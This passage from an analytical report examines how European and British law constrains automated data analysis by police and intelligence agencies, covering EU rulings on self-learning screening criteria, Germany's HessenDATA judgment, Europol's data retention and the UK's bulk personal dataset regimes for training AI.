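The directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria. The judges concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. They also reasoned that because artificial intelligence can be opaque, it may be impossible to establish why a program flagged a particular passenger. An officer could not then review the match properly, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it as discriminatory.

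These reasons apply to different systems. The first is about who controls the criteria, and the second is about whether anyone can explain the result. Four hypothetical passenger-screening systems show the difference.

| System | Changes its own criteria? | Can an officer explain a match? | Likely result under the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules written by customs officers | No | Yes | Allowed |
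| A short scorecard with weights learned from past cases, which officials then approve and fix | No | Yes | Probably allowed |
| A large neural network, trained once and then fixed | No | Often not | Doubtful |
| A short scorecard that resets its own weights every night | Yes | Yes | Barred |

The second system uses machine learning, yet it seems to satisfy both reasons. Officials know the weights before the system scans the first passenger, and an officer can see that a match came mainly from the payment method and the route. So the ruling does not target learning from data as such. The fourth system breaks the rule because no person approved its weights, even though anyone could read them each morning.

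The neural network is the hard case. Its settings are fixed in advance, so a government lawyer could call its criteria pre-determined. But if the officer sees only a score of 0.93, she has nothing to check against the passenger's circumstances, and the court's second reason applies in full. Software can estimate which details raised the score, but the estimates may not reflect how the network reached it. The court has not ruled on a fixed model of this kind. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used her data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. This suggests the court would be unlikely to accept the argument that a model is too complicated to explain.

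One reasonable objection to the court's position is that a criterion can be easy to explain and still be inaccurate. "He paid in cash" is perfectly clear but may be nearly worthless, while a model nobody can fully explain might flag half as many innocent people. A passenger pulled out of a queue may prefer the model. Part of the answer is that she also needs to know what she has to rebut. A judge can conclude from good test results that the system as a whole is reliable, but the passenger can't learn from them why it flagged her. A government would need both the measured error rate and a reason specific to the person, and the ruling is much more precise about the reason.

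The French algorithms, as the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement described them, resemble the first row of the table, which covers fixed instructions that people wrote from experience. *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* does not mention machine learning, but the prime minister's authorisation must specify the design parameters, and a system that rewrote its own parameters would soon fall outside it. The risk is more likely to come from people updating the parameters often, while the CNCTR has seven days to study the result at each renewal.

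### Britain after Brexit

The two judgments of October 2020 came twelve weeks before EU law ceased to apply in Britain. In July 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal applied the first of them, *Privacy International*, and declared the old section 94 regime incompatible with EU law. British courts need not follow *Ligue des droits humains*, because it came in 2022, eighteen months after EU law ceased to apply there.

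The EU still has leverage over British practice through its data adequacy decisions. Under EU law, personal data can flow freely to a country outside the bloc if the European Commission decides that the country protects data in a way "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The Commission adopted two adequacy decisions for Britain in June 2021, one for general use and one for police and criminal justice data. In December 2025 it renewed both until December 2031. Without them, a French company sending customer records to Leeds would need special contract terms or another legal basis, and police forces would have to justify transfers in other ways.

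An adequacy decision covers a country's surveillance laws as well as its rules for businesses. The Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of what American intelligence agencies could do with the data. While Britain was an EU member, it could argue that national security was its own affair. Now the Commission has to assess Britain's whole surveillance system, including powers that EU law would not govern in France or Germany.

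Bulk acquisition under the 2016 Act looks the most exposed, because it is close to what the court ruled out in *Privacy International*. The Act adds safeguards that section 94 lacked, above all the double lock. The Commission gave weight to these, and to IPCO's inspections, the tribunal and British membership of the European Convention on Human Rights. It is unknown whether the Luxembourg judges would agree. Any national court in the EU could refer the question to them if someone challenged a data transfer to Britain, and the Commission's case would be weaker if Britain left the Convention.

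Britain has accepted firmer terms for airline passengers. Its 2020 trade agreement with the EU requires it to use specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria when software screens records from EU flights, and forbids decisions based only on automated processing if they significantly harm a passenger. Neither the agreement nor general British data protection law bans self-learning systems, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that law's restrictions on fully automated decisions. The Commission considered the act before renewing its adequacy decision and still found British protection equivalent to the EU's, so the flow of data from the EU would probably not be at immediate risk if a British agency adopted a system that the court's 2022 ruling would bar in Belgium.

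## Police data-analysis platforms in Germany and at Europol

Several German police forces use software to search records they already hold, unlike the French algorithms, which search data held by phone and internet companies. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that searching police records this way can still be a serious interference with people's rights, because combining records can reveal things that no single record did.

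### What HessenDATA does

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program made by the American software company Palantir. Hesse's police use it under the name HessenDATA. Until then officers had to search separate databases, each with its own rules and authorised users. The state government argued that police were missing warnings of serious crime because the information was spread across these databases. It cited the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, which had exposed how poorly the police shared information internally.

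A platform of this kind works in four steps:

1. It copies records from the separate databases into one pool and updates them regularly.
2. It works out which records concern the same person, for example by matching a name, a date of birth and a phone number.
3. It links people who share something, such as an address, a car, a phone call or a police report.
4. When an officer looks someone up, it returns a profile and a diagram of that person's connections.

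The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the court's judgment on the law behind HessenDATA, describes the platform's data sources. Three databases fed it automatically: one of law enforcement records, one of data kept to prevent crime, and a case management system covering all police business. The platform also used data from seized phones, records of phone traffic and internal police messages. It had no direct connection to the internet and used no files from the domestic intelligence services. The 2,099 people with access used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

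### How a witness joins a suspect's network

The case management system matters most to people who have done nothing wrong, because its complaints, investigation reports and notes on traffic accidents include the names of those who reported a crime, witnessed one or were hurt.

Suppose a nurse sees a car hit a cyclist. An officer puts her name, address and phone number in the accident report. The driver rings her twice that week, hoping she will support his insurance claim. Two years later, detectives suspect him of selling cocaine, seize his phone and look him up on the platform. It links him to the nurse twice, through the report and through the phone. Both links come from the same accident, though they look like independent evidence of a relationship. If another suspect lives in her block of flats, a third link connects her to that suspect.

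Every record here is correct. An officer who reads the accident report will quickly resolve the matter, but one who looks only at the diagram may start investigating her. Such networks also grow quickly. If the driver has 150 contacts and each of them has 150 more, up to 22,500 people could be two steps from him.

The software can also mistake one person for another, for example by merging the records of two men with the same name and date of birth and attributing one man's convictions to the other.

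Franziska Görlitz of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights group that brings test cases, said in heise's *Police Data Analysis* that "people end up in police databases quite quickly." But Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone recorded there counted as involved.

### The ruling of 16 February 2023

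Two groups of complainants challenged the almost identical laws in Hesse and Hamburg. They relied on the German right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over information about themselves.

German law already restricted the reuse of police data. To use data for a new purpose, police must normally show that the purpose is important enough to justify collecting the data again by equally intrusive means. For example, they cannot use a recording from a bugged flat in a murder case to investigate shoplifting. The judges decided that this rule was no longer sufficient by itself, because it dated from a time when people read the files and the amount of work involved limited what the police could learn. Software can produce profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have compiled by hand, so the analysis is a new interference and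 needs its own justification, even if the police obtained every record lawfully.

The judges required stronger justification for more serious interference, and the seriousness depends mainly on the data and the method. Interference is less serious if the law excludes data about witnesses, biometric data or material from phone taps, or if officers can only check a known name against the files. It is more serious if the software searches for statistical oddities without a specific lead, or rates how dangerous someone is.

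| What the analysis can do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Draw on wide data with few limits on method | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Reveal less, because the law restricts data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or the protection of something especially important |
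| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or identify only risky places | Compliance with the existing limits on reuse |

An "identifiable danger" exists only if specific facts show roughly what might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved.

Hesse and Hamburg had put almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest test applied. But their laws allowed police to analyse data in any "justified individual case" to help prevent serious crimes, before any danger of such crimes existed. Hesse replied that in practice its police used this power only if they suspected that someone had already committed a serious crime and expected similar ones to follow. The judges noted that the statute did not contain these conditions. They assessed the law by what it permitted, whatever the police intended and whatever the software could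 currently do. This is a sensible way to judge a power to use software, because a supplier can add functions in an update without a vote in parliament.

The hearing also showed that the existing rules on reuse achieved little. The police were supposed to label data with its origin so that the software could exclude material from especially intrusive surveillance, but everyone who addressed labelling agreed that the police were not doing it.

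The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police there had never used. It let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under tight conditions that included a written justification for each analysis. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases had relied on the unconstitutional provision. A separate power to analyse data to avert a danger survived in both states without the court approving it, only because the complainants had not properly argued that it violated their rights.

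### Self-learning systems and hidden discrimination

Neither law ruled out artificial intelligence. The judges were concerned about systems that refine police profiles or create new ones, then combine them. As such a system moves away from what its programmers wrote, its conclusions about a person become harder to check. The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If a state wants to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, its parliament must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

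The German ruling is less absolute than the EU court's objection to self-learning criteria for airline passengers, because a German parliament can still allow self-learning systems if it sets a high enough threshold and adds the necessary safeguards. The German judges did not specify those safeguards because the complainants had not properly raised the issue. They also warned that even a fixed program can be too complex to scrutinise.

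The judges accepted that automation might reduce discrimination, but saw a risk that it would amplify it. If officers patrol one district twice as often as another, they will record more of its residents as suspects, witnesses and complainants. A program that treats links to people in police files as a warning sign will then rate those residents as riskier, even if it has no data on ethnicity, religion or nationality. The judges said that lawmakers must ensure that the data is good and that its selection does not have discriminatory effects, but did not prescribe a test for this.

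They also warned that outsiders might secretly read or alter the data if the software came from private companies or foreign states. Bavaria was introducing a Palantir system at the time. Its interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, pointed to a source code review by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Such a review can look for hidden ways to extract data, but it cannot establish whether the links between people are meaningful.

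### New state laws and new complaints

The ruling set out how parliaments could draft a lawful power, and many began to do so. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of legislation by the federal government and the states, with constitutional complaints already pending against two of the new laws.

One complaint concerns Hesse's revised law. The Federal Constitutional Court asked for outside opinions, and Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) responded in March for the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. Their *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* criticised the law for its vague wording and for leaving the methods open, and questioned whether anyone could properly audit the system.

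The other concerns Bavaria, whose parliament added Article 61a to the state's police act in 2024. The Bavarian platform, VeRA, is also based on Gotham. In July 2025 the lawyer Bijan Moini filed a complaint for the GFF on behalf of eight people, set out in Moini (2025), *Verfassungsbeschwerde*. According to the GFF, the laws passed in Hesse, Bavaria and elsewhere since the ruling still do not meet the court's requirements.

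Baden-Württemberg bought Palantir's software before it had a law for using it. Its government told the state parliament that the police had based their contract on a framework agreement, open to every German state, that Bavaria negotiated with Palantir in March 2022. Parliament approved the funding in December 2024. The government emphasised that officials had started drafting the law before the contract was signed, but parliament did not pass it until November 2025. By then the state was committed to paying for the software, which made it harder to refuse police the power to use it or to choose limits it could not meet.

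The government also argued, in a reply to a petition, that explaining the platform's functions and planned uses would give criminals valuable information about police methods. Some secrecy of this sort is reasonable. But the Constitutional Court had said that officials must publish any detailed rules that a parliament leaves them to write, because people rarely discover that the police have analysed their data and so cannot challenge the analysis in court.

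Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the court's options for reducing the intrusion, especially the option of choosing which databases to include. A likely reason is that these options conflict with the software's purpose. Police buy it to find connections they did not expect, and a witness statement in an old file may contain one.

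Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that a permanent pool of data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious interference even before anyone searches it, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods or thresholds for inclusion. The police already hold each record lawfully, but the pool lets an officer obtain in seconds a profile that did not previously exist.

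### The federal plans in late 2026

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and criminal investigators generally. It has proposed three bills that would let the authorities use automated data analysis and compare a photograph of someone's face with images from the internet. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated them on 8 July 2026. On 20 October, the Bundestag notice *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the analysis powers as planned.

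They are separate from the new Federal Police Act, which the Bundestag passed on its second attempt on 25 September, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). The act covers live biometric matching, among other things.

At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September, nearly all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes to the three bills, as Köver (2026) reported in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, called automated analysis probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had needed to decide on in 25 years. He said the rules still needed basic work.

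*Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) criticises the bill on criminal procedure for setting low thresholds and not requiring investigators to get a judge's order. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) argues that the plans for the BKA and the Federal Police leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective remedy. The Constitutional Court did not have to answer most of these questions in 2023, so it may well face them next.

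The internet search would affect even more people. In its statement on the drafts, the GFF (2026) pointed out that the search could involve anyone whose picture or voice is online, including people who never agreed to publication, and that comparing someone's data interferes with their rights even if there is no match. The 2023 judgment supports this only in part. The judges held that analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses, but that the interference is less serious if the comparison takes seconds and a non-match has no consequences.

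The EU's AI Act forbids the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build a recognition database. The BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, told the hearing that the police could avoid the ban by using an outside service such as PimEyes, a face search engine. Köver objected that the police would then be relying on services that break the same rule.

### The police case and its evidence

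Hesse told the court that terrorism and organised crime investigations produce ever more data in incompatible formats, and that officers cannot search it all by conventional means, particularly when time is short. Dirk Peglow, chairman of the detectives' union BDK, complained after the ruling that his colleagues were working as they had 20 years earlier while crime moved online. Herbert Reul, interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, which also uses Palantir software, called it "crazy" to do without modern technology for preventing crime. Schalamon (2026) reported in *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software* that he wants a European alternative to the American product.

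Hesse may need one soon because its licence is due to expire in 2027. Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former data protection commissioner, agrees that dependence on a foreign company is dangerous. *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (Kelber, 2026) calls for open systems that independent experts can inspect. A European supplier would reduce the dependence, but its diagrams would still include the nurse from the accident.

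The public evidence that the platforms work consists mostly of individual successes. n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) mentions murder and child abuse cases, where quickly connecting two files may save a life. The Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis can produce useful intelligence that less intrusive methods could not produce as effectively, but this was a legal finding, and the judges did not measure how often it happens. Hesse gave the court figures on users and cases, but not on crimes prevented or innocent people investigated.

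An independent review of randomly chosen cases would be better evidence, as it would for Britain's bulk powers, especially if it checked whether an ordinary database search would have found the same thing. The judges suggested random checks as one form of oversight, and said a law might have to require the state to monitor how complex software performs over time.

### Europol's large datasets

Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, analyses data from national police forces to find connections across borders. It cannot arrest anyone. The data increasingly consists of the full contents of phones, servers and message archives, including information about everyone who happens to appear in them.

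A 2016 EU regulation allowed Europol to process data only on certain groups of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. Analysts therefore had to sort the people in a dataset into these categories, but they often could not do so until they had analysed the data. Europol kept the data in the meantime, and the Guardian reported in January 2022 that it had accumulated at least four petabytes, enough to fill about 16,000 phones with 256 gigabytes of storage each.

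The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU bodies, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and formally reprimanded it in 2020. In January 2022 the watchdog announced an order giving Europol six months to categorise the people in each new dataset, after which it had to delete data on anyone without an established link to crime. Europol had a year to comply for the data it already held. It objected that the investigations it supports often last longer than six months.

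EU lawmakers sided with Europol in an amended regulation that took effect on 28 June 2022, before the deadline for the old data. It gives Europol 18 months to categorise people, which Europol can extend to three years, and lets it keep uncategorised data for as long as Europol is supporting a specific investigation. Transitional rules allowed national authorities to have these terms applied to data Europol already held, including data covered by the order. The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the transitional rules, arguing that they retroactively legalised the storage and undermined the supervisor's independence. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case because the supervisor was not entitled to bring it, and did not decide whether the argument was right.

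The supervisor had the access and the legal power to find a fault and order an end to it, which is more than many overseers have. Its order lost much of its effect within six months because lawmakers changed the rule it was enforcing. They were entitled to change it, and a six-month limit may have been too short for a complicated case. The people whose data was held, many of whom had no known connection with any crime, had no practical way to object.

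### AI and the encrypted phone networks

In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals. Europol helped to analyse the messages and later counted more than 115 million conversations among over 60,000 users. Reading one conversation a minute would take one person about 1,200 working years. In 2021 investigators obtained hundreds of millions more messages from another network, Sky ECC. By June 2023 Europol counted 6,558 arrests worldwide following the EncroChat operation. That total is stronger evidence that the messages were useful than a few chosen cases would be, but it doesn't show whether any AI that helped to sort them was useful.

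Software can translate such messages, group photographs of drugs or guns, and prioritize apparent death threats for review. Europol began developing machine learning models with EncroChat data in 2020. According to internal documents that journalists later obtained, the supervisor's inspectors found that Europol had not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy.

Mistakes in sorting messages can harm defendants as well as investigations. A model trained to find incriminating messages may rank "I told him I want no part of this" near the bottom, where neither the detective nor the defence will see it. In a 2024 case about EncroChat, the EU's Court of Justice held that a criminal court must disregard evidence likely to have a major influence on its findings if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. It is not yet clear how much a defendant must be told about the software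 that selected the messages.

The 2022 regulation expressly allows Europol to train and test algorithms on personal data in research projects. Europol must first assess the risks and inform the supervisor. It must also work in a separate environment and document the process in enough detail for others to verify the accuracy of the results. This duty to examine accuracy is firmer than anything in the Strasbourg court's criteria for bulk interception, but the regulation sets no maximum error rate.

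People can get compensation from Europol, at least if the harm becomes public. Slovak police investigating the murder of the journalist Ján Kuciak asked Europol to extract data from phones belonging to the businessman Marián Kočner, and newspapers later printed his intimate messages. In March 2024 the Court of Justice awarded him €2,000 and held that he did not have to prove whether Europol or Slovakia had leaked the messages. Kočner knew that the police had his phones and could read his messages in the press, whereas someone whose number is stored in another person's phone would probably never learn that Europol had it.

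## Bulk personal datasets and AI in the UK intelligence agencies

Britain's intelligence agencies also search data that other organisations have compiled, such as passenger lists and phone directories. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, such a file is a bulk personal dataset if most of the people in it are of no interest to the agency and are unlikely to become so. The agencies have long used these datasets to identify suspects. They now also train AI models on some of the files, and Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 partly for that reason.

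### What the files contain

An official summary from 2015, which Anderson reproduced in his 2023 review, lists six kinds of dataset: law enforcement and intelligence, travel, communications, finance, population (such as passport details) and commerce. The agencies obtain some datasets openly and others covertly. In 2016 the chair of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called the full list "pretty mundane". Most of the files hold basic biographical details, but Anderson confirmed that a small proportion contain material comparable to the content of people's messages.

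Suppose an informant tells MI5 about a man called Martin, aged about 40, who flew from Antalya to Luton in the first week of March. Airline records might list 25 Martins, and passport records might show that four of them are the right age. A phone directory could then supply their numbers. This takes minutes, without anyone being followed. But the search works only if the agency holds the details of everyone on those flights, and at least three of the four remaining Martins have nothing to do with the case.

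The agencies have relied on such files for more than a century, but the Intelligence and Security Committee first made the practice public in March 2015. The committee criticised the lack of legal restrictions on acquiring, storing, sharing and destroying the data. The government accepted its recommendations, and most of the new rules, in Part 7 of the 2016 Act, came into force in the summer of 2018.

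Under Part 7, an agency needs a warrant to keep or examine a dataset, and the warrant must pass the double lock. The warrant can cover every dataset of a described type (a class warrant) or one particular dataset (a specific warrant). The agency needs a specific warrant if the dataset contains health records, certain other private information or a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data. For health records, the minister must also find the case exceptional and compelling. IPCO cannot say publicly whether the agencies have used this power, but it reported no breaches of the health-record safeguards in 2024.

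Part 7 does not control how an agency acquires a dataset. It also does not apply to the police, although the National Crime Agency follows similar rules voluntarily.

### Anderson's case for lighter rules

By 2023 the agencies were complaining that Part 7 was too cumbersome. Anderson agreed, after he and his team had spent long periods with each of them. At MI5 the median time to obtain a new warrant was more than three months, by which time some data had lost its value. At bases overseas, military staff could lawfully hold a dataset that intelligence officers in the same room could not copy to their own terminals without a warrant. The officers could not ask their military colleagues to search it for them either, because that might circumvent the Act.

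The delays particularly hampered AI research. Developers try one training set after another, and they need varied data to make a model accurate and fair. Their standard sources include text from billions of web pages, which companies and universities use freely. Before an agency could get a warrant for such a collection, it had to check the contents for private information, and some collections were too large and disorganised to check thoroughly. The agencies told Anderson that bright data scientists, who are hard to recruit, were baffled by waiting months for permission to use standard training data.

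Anderson recommended a lighter regime for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers, podcasts and company registers. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ about 8%. Anderson made the lighter regime conditional on a judicial commissioner approving each dataset or class of datasets.

Liberty and Privacy International told him that the existing safeguards were already "minimal" and "wholly inadequate". Privacy International argued that no technological change since 2016 had stopped Part 7 from achieving its aims, and that the safeguards needed strengthening.

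Anderson was right that it makes little sense to guard an online encyclopaedia as if it were a file of medical records. But, as he acknowledged, an agency can do things with public data that a company cannot, because it can combine the data with intercepted messages and the contents of hacked phones. His evidence suggests that the agencies had caused some of the delay, since MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying its own procedures. The agencies told him that the double lock was "reasonably efficient", and he ranked it as the least of their problems with Part 7. Parliament nevertheless removed ministers from the process for low-privacy data.

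### The test for low privacy

The 2024 amendments added two regimes to the original one.

| | Part 7 | Part 7A | Part 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Datasets an agency holds | Datasets an agency holds in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy | Datasets that stay with a third party |
| Who authorises it | A minister | The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head | A minister |
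| What the judicial commissioner approves | The warrant | The finding that people have little or no expectation of privacy, unless an approved category covers the dataset | The warrant |

*Normal procedure. Urgent cases follow different rules.*

To qualify for Part 7A under section 226A of the Act, a dataset must be of such a nature that the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Officials must consider five listed factors and all the other circumstances. Under the government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the factors are aids to judgement, so a dataset can qualify even if none of them applies, or fail even if several do.

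The judicial commissioner has a narrower role than under Part 7, reviewing only the agency's conclusion that the dataset meets the privacy test. The agency decides whether keeping the data is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner must still respect the Act's general privacy duties.

An agency can also ask a commissioner to approve a whole category, such as academic papers. It can then add any dataset it judges to fall within the category without returning to a commissioner. The wording of a category can therefore matter more than the decision on any one dataset. Shortly before the new regime began, the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, and IPCO raised concerns about their definitions.

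### Applying the test to public posts

Suppose GCHQ wants to keep 40 million posts that a company has scraped from the public pages of a social network. Three million people in Britain wrote them. Officials would have to consider the five factors:

1. The nature of the data. Most of the posts are about football, television and the weather, but some mention a miscarriage, a religious conversion or a debt.
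2. Whether the people concerned made the data public or agreed to its publication. The authors did, though some were 14 at the time, and many posts name friends who had no say.
3. Whether someone published it under editorial standards. Nobody did.
4. How widely known the data is. Everybody has heard of the network, but a typical post may have had 30 readers.
5. How far others have already used it in public. If universities and companies have worked with the same collection for years, this supports GCHQ's case.

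An official could defend either answer. The case against seems stronger, because ten years of one woman's posts in a searchable file reveal much more about her than any single post does. The case for would be much stronger if the collection contained only posts by newspapers and government departments.

Sensitive posts would not necessarily disqualify the collection. Under *Bulk personal datasets*, officials need not check every record in a very large dataset, and a very small amount of more private material need not change the overall assessment. But if only 1% of the 40 million posts were sensitive, that would still be 400,000 posts. If an analyst comes across private information and the agency concludes that it fails the test, the agency must stop using that part of the dataset. It must then remove the information and either delete it or seek a Part 7 warrant. This safeguard relies on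 somebody noticing the private information, and a developer can train a model on all the posts without reading any of them.

Officials may also consider where the data comes from. The code treats it as relevant that, in some countries, sets of personal data are commonly available on public forums, free or for a fee. Anderson had considered a similar case, in which hackers dump sensitive personal data in a little-known part of the dark web. He pointed out that the data's availability would favour the lighter regime, but that its private nature, the lack of consent, the lack of editing and its obscurity would count against it. The code's example is troubling for the same reasons, including that people whose records are often stolen have not agreed to give up their privacy, even if they may have little left.

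### Data used only for training

Under the code, data that would not normally qualify may still do so if the agency will use it only for "capability development", which includes building and testing machine learning models. Anderson had thought the intended use might be relevant, but he took no position because the agencies had not presented a developed case.

The argument for this rule is that a developer training a translation model wants to capture the patterns of a language and has no interest in looking anyone up. After discussing the point with the agencies at some length, IPCO agreed that the use of the data is relevant, but not that training a model necessarily indicates a low expectation of privacy. It wrote that, depending on the purpose of the model, the use "might actually suggest the contrary".

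GCHQ could use the 40 million posts to train one model that translates slang and another that predicts people's religion from the way they write. Both would count as capability development, but the second would turn people's public remarks into a tool for discovering what they and others had chosen to keep private, so IPCO was right to reject a general rule.

An agency may define a category of datasets by its use, such as research and capability development. It then needs separate authorisation to use those datasets for anything else. IPCO has warned that such a category must have "appropriate parameters" before a commissioner will approve it.

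### Searching other people's databases

An agency can sometimes search a dataset without having its own copy, for example by searching a travel company's booking records on the company's computers. Part 7 did not cover this, and after a review in 2019 IPCO recommended that the government consider bringing such access under its oversight. Part 7B does so by requiring a warrant, a rule that was due to take effect in April 2025.

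IPCO warned that these warrants may involve a great deal of uncertainty, because the agency often knows little about what the third party holds. Access is also hard to audit, because in many cases it may be technically impossible to record the searches, and in others a record would endanger the operation. If the travel company's system logged every search, its staff could see whom MI5 was investigating.

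If an agency kept its own list of searches, an inspector could check whether each had a good reason, but could not confirm that the list was complete without the company's log. Part 7B therefore improves the legal limits on this access more than it improves outside checking.

### What the agencies do with AI

The most detailed public account of the agencies' use of AI is still Anderson's, based on what they told him in 2023. By then they had used machine learning for many years to convert images to text, translate languages, process audio and pick items of interest out of huge datasets. He found that the software sorted material to help people make decisions.

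He gave two recent examples. GCHQ's researchers used bulk personal datasets to build a model that searches for words in English and a foreign language at the same time. An analyst who cannot read the language can use it to find the documents worth translating. MI5 said analysts could label images to train software to detect firearms, then concentrate on the images it flagged.

In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said their agencies were using AI for tasks ranging from summarising material to generating ideas, and were training it to look for weaknesses in their own operations. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* quotes the statement, which does not specify which agency was doing what.

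Privacy International concluded in research published in November 2026 that agencies are likely to be using AI to analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. It acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practices and the capabilities of AI tools.

Its British evidence is mostly about money and computing. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that the government had hired Amazon Web Services to host data for the intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology. The contract and the funding give the agencies the means to use more AI, but don't show what they use it for. Some of the more alarming evidence is American, such as the reported use of AI to review the social media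 accounts of student visa holders.

British agencies very probably use software to map relationships, because GCHQ was already linking web visits to user accounts in 2008 and the technique is common in business. There is much less public evidence that they predict people's movements or analyse their sentiments. Anderson's account is more than three years old and probably understates what the agencies now do, because AI has improved so much since then. Neither he nor Privacy International gives an error rate for any of these tools.

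### Can software invade privacy?

The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy because it is not sentient. The British government made a related argument to the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch*. Few people feel that a spam filter invades their privacy by scanning their email.

Software can also reduce what officials see. If MI5 obtains 50,000 photographs from a server and wants to find pictures of guns, an analyst may have to look through thousands of strangers' photographs of weddings and children. If a detector picks out 500 likely images, she can look at only those and won't see most of the strangers' photographs.

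Both European courts have held that automated processing can interfere with privacy even when no human examines the data. One good reason is that software can produce new information about a person. Suppose a model infers from a woman's posts that she sympathises with a banned group, and an analyst sees only her name and a score. The agency now has an assessment of her politics and may act on it, even though no official has read her posts and the model may have missed sarcasm that a human reader might have noticed.

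Another is that AI can increase the number of people under investigation. In the time the analyst with the gun detector once took to look at 50,000 images from one server, she can now check 500 from each of 100 servers, with the software scanning five million in total. IPCO (2025) names this possible increase as one of its two principal interests in AI. The other is how AI may change the intrusion on the people under investigation and on others caught up in the investigation.

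The seriousness of an intrusion is therefore better judged by whether the processing produces information about an identifiable person, and what the agency may do with that information, than by whether a human looks. Software that rates the loyalty of a message's sender may affect her greatly, even if the rating stays in a database for years before an official sees it, while software that translates the message and discards the result affects her little.

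Researchers have tried to make such judgements more consistent. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023) sets out a framework for assessing whether intrusion is proportionate. The paper comes from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It draws on interviews and focus groups with people in government, national security and law enforcement, and with outside legal experts. It also compares practitioners' judgement with an approach based on metrics. Metrics could make applications easier to compare, but the simplest one, the number of people whose records the software scans, would give the same score to a phone directory and a list of clinic patients of the same length.

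Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* describes a later study of the British public's attitudes to intrusion by humans and machines in national security work. The study found that people knew little about what the agencies do. This makes it hard to argue that the public has knowingly accepted machine processing as harmless.

### How IPCO inspects AI

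IPCO adopted a formal "Scope of Interest in AI" to decide which systems its inspectors should ask about. According to its 2024 report, the scope covers tools that help officials apply for surveillance powers, carry out authorised surveillance, analyse the results, or manage how they store, share and delete data. It includes commercial products and AI features in everyday software, which is sensible because an agency could acquire such features through a routine update.

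Inspectors look for systems that can work autonomously, adapt to new information or generate outputs such as text and predictions. IPCO is particularly interested in whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion, but accuracy is not one of its main interests.

The commissioner also has a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts. In April 2025 the panel published an aid for assessing whether an AI model is proportionate and suitable for its task. The aid covers the model's initial idea, development, application and the use of its results. According to IPCO, the last stage includes who has access to the results, how models feed into one another, and how staff report harmful outcomes. These are good questions for an inspector to ask, but IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page says the panel's advice is not IPCO policy.

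### Training, inference and deletion

Parliament wrote the 2016 Act mainly for analysts who look up records. Anderson suggested in 2023 that the law might need to focus less on how agencies acquire bulk data and more on how they use it, and that it should address fairness and discrimination as well as privacy. He also said the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, could have a larger role. Privacy International wants Parliament to prohibit some uses, especially in automated decision-making. It also points out that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law.

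Privacy International suspects that most agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". That description understates the British controls on datasets, which include warrants and inspections. It fits the controls on trained models better, because the Act is unclear about three stages in a model's life.

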